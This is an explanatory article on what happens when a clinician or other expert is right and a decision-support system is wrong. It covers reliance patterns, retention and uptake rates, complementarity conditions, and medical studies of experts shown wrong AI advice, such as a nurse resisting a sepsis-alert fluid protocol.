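# When the human expert is right and the decision-support system is wrong

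## What does it mean for the human to be right and the machine wrong?

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who makes the final decision. Hospitals use such systems to flag patients who may be getting worse, radiologists use them to mark suspicious areas on scans, and courts and parole boards use them to estimate the risk that someone will offend again. Both the software and the people it advises make errors, and much of the research compares how often each is right. A narrower question concerns cases in which the person would have decided correctly alone but the software advises otherwise.

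Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (Schellmann, 2026) describes such a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, was listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Because of the alert, the charge nurse told Hart to room the woman at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys could not cope with so much fluid and that it might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.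 An earlier Associated Press account, published in Euronews as *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), ends slightly differently, with a slow infusion of fluids. In both accounts, the woman did not get the rapid dose that the protocol required.

The machine's advice, given by the alert and its attached protocol, was to treat this woman for sepsis with fluids immediately. The physician's order was the final decision, and it was an override because it went against that advice. Hart's own judgment was separate from both and is the easiest of the three to overlook. If he had given in, the hospital's records could have shown an alert and a matching treatment, with no sign that anyone at the bedside had disagreed.

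Leaving the final decision aside for a moment, four situations are possible.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | Both have the correct answer | The human has the correct answer and the advice could spoil it |
| **Human wrong** | The advice has the correct answer and the human could spoil it | Neither has the correct answer |

### The eight reliance patterns

Each of the four situations can end in a right or wrong final decision, giving eight outcomes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, write each outcome as a three-digit code called a reliance pattern. The digits show whether the human's own judgment, the machine's advice and the final decision, in that order, were right (1) or wrong (0).

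| Pattern | Human's own judgment | Machine's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | Both were right and the answer stood |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | Both were right and the person changed course anyway |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Corrective override |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | Abandoned correct judgment |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | The advice corrected the person |
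| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Harmful override |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Both were wrong and the person found the answer anyway |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Both were wrong and the error stood |

Suppose a radiologist checks a head scan for bleeding before seeing the software's result. She spots a small bleed, but the software marks the scan as clear. If she reports the bleed anyway, the pattern is 101. If she decides she was mistaken and reports a normal scan, it is 100. On the next scan, she sees nothing, but the software marks a real bleed. If she looks again, finds it and reports it, the pattern is 011. If she takes the mark for an artefact and reports a normal scan, it is 010.

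To assign these codes, one needs the correct answer and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and ordinary work seldom supplies either. In the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse, the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the machine's output. Hart heard about the flag before he examined the woman, so strictly speaking his case has no first digit. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody has the correct answer at the time of the decision, and that the machine's prediction would be redundant if anybody did. The codes therefore describe decisions after the fact, and a nurse at the bedside cannot use them to work out which pattern she is in.

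Two rates summarise how people handle disagreement. The retention rate is the share of cases ending in a right decision among those where the human was right and the machine wrong. The uptake rate is the same share among cases where the human was wrong and the machine right. Writing N(101) for the number of cases with pattern 101, and so on:

retention rate = N(101) / (N(101) + N(100))

uptake rate = N(011) / (N(011) + N(010))

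The retention rate is also called relative self-reliance, and the uptake rate relative AI reliance. Two studies in Campagner and colleagues show why either rate is of little use without the other. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI system. They made 202 corrective overrides and abandoned 21 correct judgments, a retention rate of 91%. But they accepted the machine's correction in only 46 cases and rejected it in 238, an uptake rate of 16%. Their retention rate was high largely because they rarely changed their judgments, right or wrong. In the other study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips with a real AI tool. They retained 64% of their contested correct judgments, abandoning 540, but accepted 77% of the machine's corrections.

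Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that human and machine together decide more accurately than either does alone. Only one of the same two studies found it. The radiologists were right 76% of the time unaided and 77% with advice from the simulated system, which was right 80% of the time on its own. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time unaided, their tool 73%, and the two together 80%, even though the endoscopists gave up more than a third of the judgments in which they were right and the tool was wrong. Whether a pairing achieves complementarity depends on how disagreements between human and machine are resolved.

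### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition and notes that the bias also includes overlooking problems that an automated system fails to flag, as people do in aviation and monitoring tasks. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is the better guide. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) credits the term to a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey.

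Both terms describe tendencies, and a single case rarely proves either. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) defines automation bias as relying on a system more than its reliability warrants, and by that definition some abandoned correct judgments involve no bias. For example, a trainee who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and knows that the software is right on 19 out of 20 such scans is right to defer to it, even though this will occasionally mean giving up a correct answer. Researchers still count abandoned correct judgments to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, traces this measure to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who called such cases negative consultations.

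The same caution applies to corrective overrides. A corrective override is a good outcome, but it takes a run of cases to show that the person could tell good advice from bad. A doctor who ignores every alert will make every possible corrective override, along with every harmful one. Campagner and colleagues list algorithm aversion among the biases that make pattern 101 more likely.

### Meehl's broken leg

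The best-known example of a justified override comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared the forecasts of human experts with those of simple statistical formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. An actuarial table shows that a certain Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but an observer knows that Glotz has a broken leg this Friday. The observer lowers the forecast to nearly zero and is right to do so. The table's accuracy on past Fridays doesn't count against this decision, because the table doesn't include information about broken legs.

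The broken leg is private information, meaning something the human can observe about a case that is not among the machine's inputs. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models will never have all the data a clinician has, such as how patients walk and answer questions. Hart's catheter may also have been private information, though neither account of the case says whether the hospital's system had the woman's dialysis on record. A human can also be right against the machine without private information. The radiologist and the software in the earlier example work from the same scan, and one of them interprets it more accurately.

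Meehl accepted that experts can notice such exceptions, but he questioned how often they do so correctly. He wanted their hunches checked the way a formula is checked, by counting hits and misses. A later review that Recht cites, by Grove and colleagues in 2000, supports his doubt. Across 136 comparisons, mechanical prediction was clearly more accurate than the human experts in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

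In terms of reliance patterns, Meehl's warning is that harmful overrides (010) will outnumber corrective ones (101). They did in four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, including the knee study, which had 238 harmful overrides and 202 corrective ones. In the bowel study, corrective overrides outnumbered harmful ones 954 to 251, so the result Meehl warned of is common but not universal. Some of the difference arises because the knee system was more accurate than the radiologists, which left them fewer machine errors to correct and more chances to override it when it was right.

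### What counts as right

All of this assumes that someone can eventually say what the right answer was. How far that holds depends on the task.

A later scan, an operation or a panel of experts can settle whether a scan shows a bleed, so it is clear what it means for the human to be right and the machine wrong. Sepsis is harder to settle. In its international treatment guideline, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single test should rule in or out, and says it can be difficult to diagnose when the infection is unconfirmed and something else may explain the failing organs. Competent doctors can disagree about such a patient, and how researchers code the case then depends on whose opinion they use as the reference.

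Other tasks involve forecasting. Recht describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees on 21 factors in the 1920s. Of the 25 men with fewer than five factors in their favour, 19 offended again. Suppose a psychiatrist had recommended release for one of the other six. In hindsight, the psychiatrist was right and the score was wrong. But the score meant roughly a three-in-four chance of reoffending, so about six of the 25 men would be expected to stay out of trouble. The psychiatrist may have seen something in the man or may have been lucky, and one case cannot show which. Meehl proposed judging forecasters only on their averages. Recht accepts that this is hard to avoid, but argues that it decides the result in advance, because if the human and the formula have the same data and only the average counts, the best statistical rule wins almost by definition. It is also hard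 to tell who was right when the decision changes what happens next, since if the board keeps a man in prison, nobody learns what he would have done outside.

In a third sort of task, the machine predicts only one of the things the decision-maker should consider. A risk score estimates whether a person will reoffend, but a judge may also have to consider whether further detention would be a fair punishment for the offence. A judge who releases someone with a high score has therefore not necessarily misjudged the risk. Ferrario and colleagues note more generally that a decision is subject to several requirements, including predictive accuracy, fairness, legal compliance and limited resources.

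In Hart's case, the flag was for sepsis, but the dispute was about fluids. Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis, so the flag may have been correct and the resulting treatment still wrong for her. It is also hard to establish whether the treatment was wrong. For septic patients with poor circulation, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours, about two litres for a person of 70 kilograms. It rates the evidence as low certainty and tells clinicians to take the individual patient into account. One retrospective study it cites linked smaller volumes to more deaths in hospital, including among patients with end-stage kidney disease. *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, a 2026 review, reports many studies in which such patients had no more complications after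 the standard dose than others did.

On the other side, Yaxley, Lesser and Campbell (2025), in *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, describe fluid overload as a constant danger for people on dialysis. They found no prospective studies of fluid resuscitation in this group, but in several retrospective studies, patients given generous and sparing treatment had similar rates of intubation and death. They conclude that doctors must keep deciding case by case. The override was reasonable because Hart had a sound medical reason to object and the physician chose a gentler treatment than the protocol's. Nobody can now find out whether it was also corrective, because that depends on what the full dose would have done to this woman.

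## Why can the machine's accuracy not reveal this failure?

Developers usually try to build the most accurate system they can. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), a paper from the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and the Allen Institute for AI, points out that this goal suits a system that works alone, while many systems only advise people. Suppose a hospital knows that its doctors are right 85% of the time and its software 90% of the time. Those two figures don't show how often the doctors are right when the software is wrong.

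The two accuracy figures put only loose limits on the number of cases in which the doctors are right and the software is wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the doctors get 150 wrong and the software gets 100 wrong. If all the software's errors fall among the doctors' 150, the number is zero, and if none of them do, it is 100. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error by one makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely, both are wrong in about 15 cases and the doctors are right in the other 85 that the software gets wrong.

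### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose the hospital can choose between two systems. System A gets 900 of the 1,000 cases right and System B gets 940. Working alone, the doctors get 850 right, including 60 of the 100 cases that A gets wrong but only 15 of the 60 that B gets wrong. They keep their correct judgment in 48 of the 60 cases where A contradicts it, but in only 5 of the 15 where B does, perhaps because they have learned that B is seldom wrong. With either system, they also reject 30 correct recommendations, and they never change an answer when the system agrees with them.

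| | With System A | With System B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right on its own | 900 | 940 |
| Both right (111) | 790 | 835 |
| Corrective override (101) | 48 | 5 |
| Abandoned correct judgment (100) | 12 | 10 |
| Advice corrects the doctor (011) | 80 | 75 |
| Harmful override (010) | 30 | 30 |
| Both wrong (000) | 40 | 45 |
| **Final decisions right** | **918** | **915** |

System B is right on 40 more cases than System A, yet doctors using B make three more errors than doctors using A. How each group compares with its own system matters more than those three errors. Doctors using A are right on 18 more cases than A alone, whereas doctors using B are right on 25 fewer than B alone.

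Part of the problem with B is that it leaves the doctors little to correct. Even if they had kept all 15 of their correct judgments that B contradicted, they would have reached only 925, still below B's own 940. The rest of the problem is that they deferred too easily, keeping only 33% of their contested correct judgments with B, compared with 80% with A. A hospital that compared only the final scores would miss this difference and conclude that the two systems are about equally good. However, because B contradicts correct doctors less often, the hospital loses slightly fewer correct judgments with B (10) than with A (12).

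The numbers are invented, but the same pattern can occur with real data. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* considers a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone. In experiments on several real datasets, the most accurate model did not always give the highest expected team performance, and training a model for team performance gave better team results. The paper argues that predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy.

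### What the retention and uptake rates add

The retention and uptake rates come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues objected that such counts don't separate people who were persuaded by the advice from those who would have given the same answer anyway, so they ask participants for a decision before showing the advice. Terminology varies in this literature. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance" as names for the same pattern, 011.

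Schemmer and colleagues also give a condition for the final decisions to beat the machine. Let D be the number of cases where the human is right and the machine wrong, and E the number where the human is wrong and the machine right. If nothing changes in the cases where the two agree, the final decisions are more accurate than the machine's when

retention rate × D > (1 − uptake rate) × E

The left side is the number of machine errors that the human corrects, and the right side is the number of correct recommendations that the human rejects. For System A, D is 60 and E is 110, so the human corrects 48 errors and rejects 30 correct recommendations. For System B, D is 15 and E is 105, so the human corrects 5 errors and again rejects 30 correct recommendations.

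Separate accuracy figures for the human and the machine give only the difference between E and D, which is how many more cases the machine gets right than the human. That difference is 50 cases for A and 90 for B. The figures don't give D, E or either of the rates.

In one part of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 100 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the software's verdict. The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the software was right on half of them. When the software contradicted a correct judgment, participants kept their answer 72% of the time and switched 28% of the time. When it contradicted a wrong judgment, they switched 30% of the time, an uptake rate only slightly higher. People who switched at random would show much the same pattern, so the 72% is better evidence of reluctance to switch than of discernment,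 although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

### When do human and machine together beat both?

The condition above concerns only the machine. Complementarity also requires the final decisions to beat the human alone, and Campagner and colleagues prove what the two requirements amount to. The proof needs only the eight reliance patterns. Counting the cases in which each party is right gives:

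final decisions right = N(111) + N(101) + N(011) + N(001)

machine right = N(111) + N(110) + N(011) + N(010)

human right = N(111) + N(110) + N(101) + N(100)

Now suppose that the final decision never departs from an answer on which human and machine agree. Patterns 110 and 001 then have no cases, and subtraction leaves:

final − machine = N(101) − N(010)

final − human = N(011) − N(100)

Complementarity means that both differences are positive, so it holds exactly when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones and the human's accepted corrections outnumber their abandoned correct judgments. System A meets both conditions (48 against 30, and 80 against 12), but System B fails the first.

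If the machine is more accurate than the human, the first requirement is enough. In that case, 011 and 010 together outnumber 101 and 100 together, so if 101 is larger than 010, then 011 must be larger than 100. If the final decision sometimes differs from both the human's and the machine's answers, N(001) − N(110) has to be added to each difference. N(001) is the number of cases where both were wrong but the final decision was right, and N(110) is the number where both were right but the final decision was wrong.

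The result also shows why a good team score is weak evidence that people keep their correct judgments. In the final score, one accepted correction offsets one abandoned correct judgment, so a team can abandon hundreds of correct judgments and still achieve complementarity if it accepts enough corrections.

### The seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions against their seven clinical studies. The accuracy figures below are theirs, and the two rates are calculated from their counts.

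| Study | Humans alone | Machine alone | Final decisions | Retention rate | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 16% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 34% |
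| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 81% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 77% |

The first four studies found no complementarity and the last three did. For the knee scans, harmful overrides outnumbered corrective ones by 36. The radiologists also wrongly changed 11 correct answers they had shared with the machine and corrected one shared error, so they got 46 fewer cases right than the machine. For the bowel lesions, corrective overrides outnumbered harmful ones by 703, and accepted corrections outnumbered abandoned judgments by 287. The endoscopists changed answers they had shared with the machine unusually often, rightly in 245 cases and wrongly in 173, which adds 72 to each margin.

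In the knee, ECG and X-ray studies, these counts don't equal the number of clinicians multiplied by the number of cases that Campagner and colleagues describe. The knee counts, for example, sum to 1,548, but 12 radiologists and 120 lesions would give 1,440.

In all four studies without complementarity, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, whose loss came mainly from rejecting good advice. They made 1,339 harmful overrides and abandoned 169 correct judgments. They kept between 85% and 91% of their correct judgments, more than clinicians did in two of the three studies that achieved complementarity. This doesn't fit the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues see here, in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, so they miss the exceptional cases in which it errs. If that were the explanation, the clinicians should have given up many correct judgments.

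If these clinicians had never given in to a wrong recommendation (a retention rate of 100%) and everything else had stayed the same, the knee, ECG and bleeding-risk teams would still have been less accurate than their machines. Only the small-bowel team would have been more accurate. The knee radiologists, however, would have narrowly beaten the machine if they had accepted 93 of its 284 corrections instead of 46.

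A dominance trap could still exist in other settings. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's advice may itself protect people when that advice is wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues note of their own experiment, and most real work has no such step. The seven studies also differ in task, clinicians and software. To show that a more accurate machine makes clinicians less likely to correct its errors, researchers would have to give comparable clinicians a more accurate and a less accurate one on the same task.

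### A better team that protects less

The colorectal study shows the opposite problem: the endoscopists improved with the tool even though they kept only 64% of their correct judgments when it disagreed with them. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) ran the original experiment, published as *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Each endoscopist diagnosed 504 video clips unaided and, at least two weeks later, the same clips with the tool's opinion on the screen.

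That delay makes the 64% hard to interpret. Endoscopists who look at a difficult lesion twice will sometimes change their minds without any advice, and such a change counts as an abandoned correct judgment whenever the tool was wrong. Some of the "wrong advice" was also probably just unclear output, since unclear output is an error under one of the study's accuracy measures and Campagner and colleagues' counts cover nearly every reading.

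Comparing totals is less sensitive to ordinary changes of mind, since these go in both directions. In Campagner and colleagues' counts of the cases where the tool was wrong, the endoscopists were right on 52% when they worked unaided and on 42% when they had its advice. Reverberi and colleagues found a similar effect with a statistical model that allows for differences between lesions and between endoscopists. Wrong advice cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to 0.54 times their unaided level, while correct advice raised them to 3.48 times. The tool was right far more often than wrong, so its advice improved diagnosis overall.

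Team accuracy and the protection of correct human judgments can therefore move in opposite directions. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that attempts to improve how people use advice can raise accuracy simply by getting them to follow more recommendations, without making them better at telling good ones from bad.

If a machine is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, a person who follows 70% of its recommendations, chosen at random, will be right 58% of the time on average. If the same person starts following 90% at random, their accuracy rises to 66%, but the share of decisions in which they correct a machine error falls from 9% to 3%. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would show the eight-point improvement but not the drop in corrections.

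Schoeffer and colleagues study settings in which people see the advice from the start, because many real decisions work that way. Records from these settings do not include the person's own first judgment, so patterns 100 and 000 look identical. Telling them apart requires specially designed tests, which a later section covers.

### Errors in common

Confidence is not enough either, even when it is calibrated. Suppose the human and the machine each attach a probability to their answer, and these probabilities are calibrated, so events given a 90% chance happen 90% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a yes or no will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two parties, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

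An invented example with 120 cases shows how a sensible rule, following whichever of two forecasters is more confident, can do worse than either forecaster alone. Each forecaster gives a 90% chance of a positive outcome to 100 cases, and 90 of those turn out positive. The 90 positives are the same for both, but the 10 negatives are different, and each forecaster gives 20% to the 10 negatives the other gets wrong. Both give 20% to the remaining 10 cases, four of which turn out positive. Each forecaster's 20% forecasts are therefore calibrated too, with four positives in 20 cases. Each forecaster alone is right on 106 of the 120 cases. The rule is right on only 96, because it picks the mistaken 90% forecast in all 20 cases where the two disagree.

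The rule fails because a forecast that is reliable on average may be unreliable in exactly the cases where the other forecaster disagrees. Peng and colleagues allow one exception: it is safe to follow a calibrated party who is completely certain. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. Otherwise, a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the outcomes. The theorem also applies only to rules based solely on the two probabilities, so it doesn't cover a doctor who gathers more information at the bedside after a disagreement.

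In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) examine how overlapping errors affect someone who doesn't know how good the machine is. This is common because developers keep changing their models and people keep finding new uses for them. In their model, the decision-maker knows how well human judgment tracks the truth and how closely the machine's predictions resemble human judgment, but not how well the machine tracks the truth. The decision-maker looks for a way to use the machine that is guaranteed not to make decisions worse for any level of machine quality within some range.

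The method is to take the machine's prediction and subtract the part that one could have predicted from the human's judgment. What remains is the machine's new contribution, and the decision-maker shifts the human estimate slightly towards it. If the machine's predictions rise with the truth by at least some minimum amount, and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the human's, a small enough shift is certain to reduce the average squared error. If the errors do tend to go in the same direction, a guaranteed gain of this kind exists only when

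shared error < machine signal × human noise

Shared error is the largest covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) that the decision-maker considers possible between the two parties' errors. Machine signal is the smallest covariance considered possible between the machine's prediction and the truth. Human noise is the share of the variance in the human's judgment that is error. The better the human's judgment, the less shared error is tolerable. If half of the variance in that judgment is error, the shared error may be up to half the machine signal, but if a tenth is error, it may be only up to a tenth. Someone who knew exactly how both parties relate to the truth would face no such limit and could benefit from almost any new information in the machine's prediction.

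Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between errors in human predictions and errors in those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, both since superseded. A correlation of 0 means no tendency to err in the same direction, and 1 means that the errors move together perfectly. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions, the correlation was 0.963. It is this high partly because of how forecasting works. If two people both give an event a 60% chance and it happens, both are 40 points too low, however differently they reasoned. For predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation was 0.216.

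The researchers tried to lower these correlations by changing the models' instructions, for example by asking for contrarian reasoning. Of 12 combinations of instructions and task, only contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments produced a negative correlation (−0.338). These instructions made the model's own predictions the least accurate of the four versions tested on that task, with an error of 0.0351, but combining them with the human predictions gave the best result. The error of the human predictions, after statistical rescaling, fell from 0.00524 to 0.00490. The most accurate version, with an error of 0.0185, lowered it only to 0.00519. All these gains are small, and they come from a formula that combined the predictions, not from people deciding what to do with advice.

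### Two machines with the same accuracy

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, tested the effect of overlap on real people. They define complementarity potential as all the error that remains when the more accurate party works alone. The inherent part comes from cases where the weaker party has a better answer, so the team only has to choose it. The collaborative part comes from cases where neither party has the right answer and the two would have to find it together.

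When the machine is more accurate than the human and each answer is either right or wrong, the inherent part is the machine's errors on cases the human gets right. In the earlier example, these are 60 of System A's 100 errors and 15 of System B's 60. The retention rate is the share of these errors that the team corrects.

Their first experiment varied what the humans knew. Participants estimated the prices of 15 houses, saw the estimate of a machine that used only facts such as size and location, and gave a final figure. Half the participants also had private information, a photograph of each house. The machine was off by an average of $163,080 in both groups. Without photographs, the final estimates were off by an average of $160,095, which was not significantly better than the machine. With photographs, they were off by $148,009, a significant improvement. The photographs increased the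 inherent potential from $42,995 to $61,970, and participants captured 45% of it instead of 34%.

The second experiment kept the humans' information constant and changed the machine. The 144 participants sorted 15 distorted photographs into categories such as dogs and cars, with advice from one of two image classifiers. Both classifiers were wrong on about 27% of the images. The researchers had trained one in the ordinary way and the other with human answers as an additional input, to encourage it to do well on images that people find hard. Participants in both groups were wrong about 30% of the time on their own. Their final error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% with the other.

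With the ordinary classifier, participants were right and the machine wrong in only 6.4% of decisions. With the complementary one, this share was 24.8%, so participants alone could have corrected nearly all the machine's errors. They also kept their correct answer in more of these cases, 89% instead of 58%, probably because the complementary classifier made its errors on images that people find easy, where they had little reason to doubt themselves. A low retention rate can therefore result from a machine that tends to contradict people on hard cases, as well as from people who are unusually compliant.

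However, the equal accuracy arose partly because Hemmer and colleagues picked the 15 images so that the two classifiers would tie. On the full test set, the complementary classifier was wrong 34% of the time and the ordinary one 27%. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still do better with the less accurate classifier across all those images.

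## Do experts keep a correct judgment when the machine contradicts it?

The people in Hemmer and colleagues' experiments priced houses and sorted photographs, which takes no special training. Other researchers have given doctors wrong advice on medical tasks, usually on purpose, and their results vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists correctly rated only 20% of the mammograms for which the software suggested a wrong rating. In another, intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of dangerous drug recommendations. Neither figure is a retention rate, and few of these experiments provide the data to calculate one.

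### Experts who decide before seeing the advice

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, come closest to measuring directly whether experts keep a correct judgment when the machine contradicts it. They studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts in the condition, judged 96 videos, about half of which showed cancer or its precursors. They judged half the videos first without AI and then with it, and the other half in the opposite order. The study used a real AI system and did not add errors to its output.

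The paper's table of decisions covers 1,034 judgments, close to the 1,056 there would be if 22 endoscopists each judged the 48 videos they first saw unaided. The rates below are calculated from the table's counts.

| | Non-experts | Experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective override (101) | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Abandoned correct judgment (100) | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Advice corrects the endoscopist (011) | 70 | 16 | 86 |
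| Harmful override (010) | 113 | 41 | 154 |
| **Retention rate** | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| **Uptake rate** | 38% | 28% | 36% |

When the system contradicted them, the endoscopists kept most of their correct diagnoses, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. They switched in 29% of cases when the system wrongly contradicted them and in 36% when it rightly did, a difference that could be due to chance. So, as with Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviews, the retention rate is better evidence that people were reluctant to switch than that they could tell when the system was wrong. The endoscopists were right 69% of the time alone and 74% with the system, which was right 85% of the time by itself.

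The paper's abstract reports that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. But according to the table, the 9% is 11 of the 122 changed decisions, and the system had been right in all 11. The endoscopists changed 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones, or about 4%.

The endoscopists mostly changed answers they were unsure of. On a confidence scale from 0 to 9, they averaged 2.80 before changing a right diagnosis to a wrong one and 3.44 before changing a wrong one to a right one. The steadiness of the system's coloured mark also gave some indication of whether the system was right. The mark had stayed on the screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82% of the changes to a right diagnosis, compared with 37.5% of the changes to a wrong one. An endoscopist who trusted only steady marks would have avoided many of the bad changes, but nobody seems to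 have told the participants this.

Doses are harder to score than diagnoses, because there may be no single right answer. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). A screen then showed a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

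The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, without a real AI system. Each doctor saw six recommendations, two of which were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Festor and colleagues assume, but did not test, that a senior colleague would most likely have rejected the advice. Stopping a safe recommendation was not necessarily harmful, since the doctor's own choice may have been just as good.

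Asking whether doctors would stop a dangerous dose is also a lenient test of their independent judgment. The doctors in the study shifted their own noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also measured each shift as a fraction of the distance between the doctor's first dose and the recommended one, and on this measure safe and unsafe advice had similar influence. A doctor could therefore refuse the machine's dose as dangerous and still move towards it. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, so some of these shifts might not have reached a real patient.

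In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses gave usable data. When the AI recommended an unsafe dose of noradrenaline, these doctors stayed well away from it, choosing doses that differed from the recommendation by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a real one.

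The doctors did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient significantly more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They probably recognised an extreme dose from the number and from what they already knew about the patient, without working out why the machine had recommended it. Doctors can reject a gross error this way, but catching a subtler one might require more checking.

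### Experts who see the advice from the start

The lowest figures come from experiments in which experts had the advice while they were still deciding. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of breast-imaging categories that helps determine what care a woman needs next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

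| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is very large, but it doesn't measure how many correct judgments the radiologists gave up. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists, and some from mammograms they would have rated wrongly anyway. If inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 80% of these 12 mammograms unaided, they kept at most a quarter of their correct judgments, or at most half if they would have been right on only 40%. Both figures are well below the endoscopists' 71%.

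A more recent experiment on mammograms did include unaided reading, and it used a commercial AI tool. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes the experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms without the tool, and again six weeks later with its marks on the images. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 in which the tool had missed a cancer and another 14 in which it had marked something as suspicious in a healthy woman.

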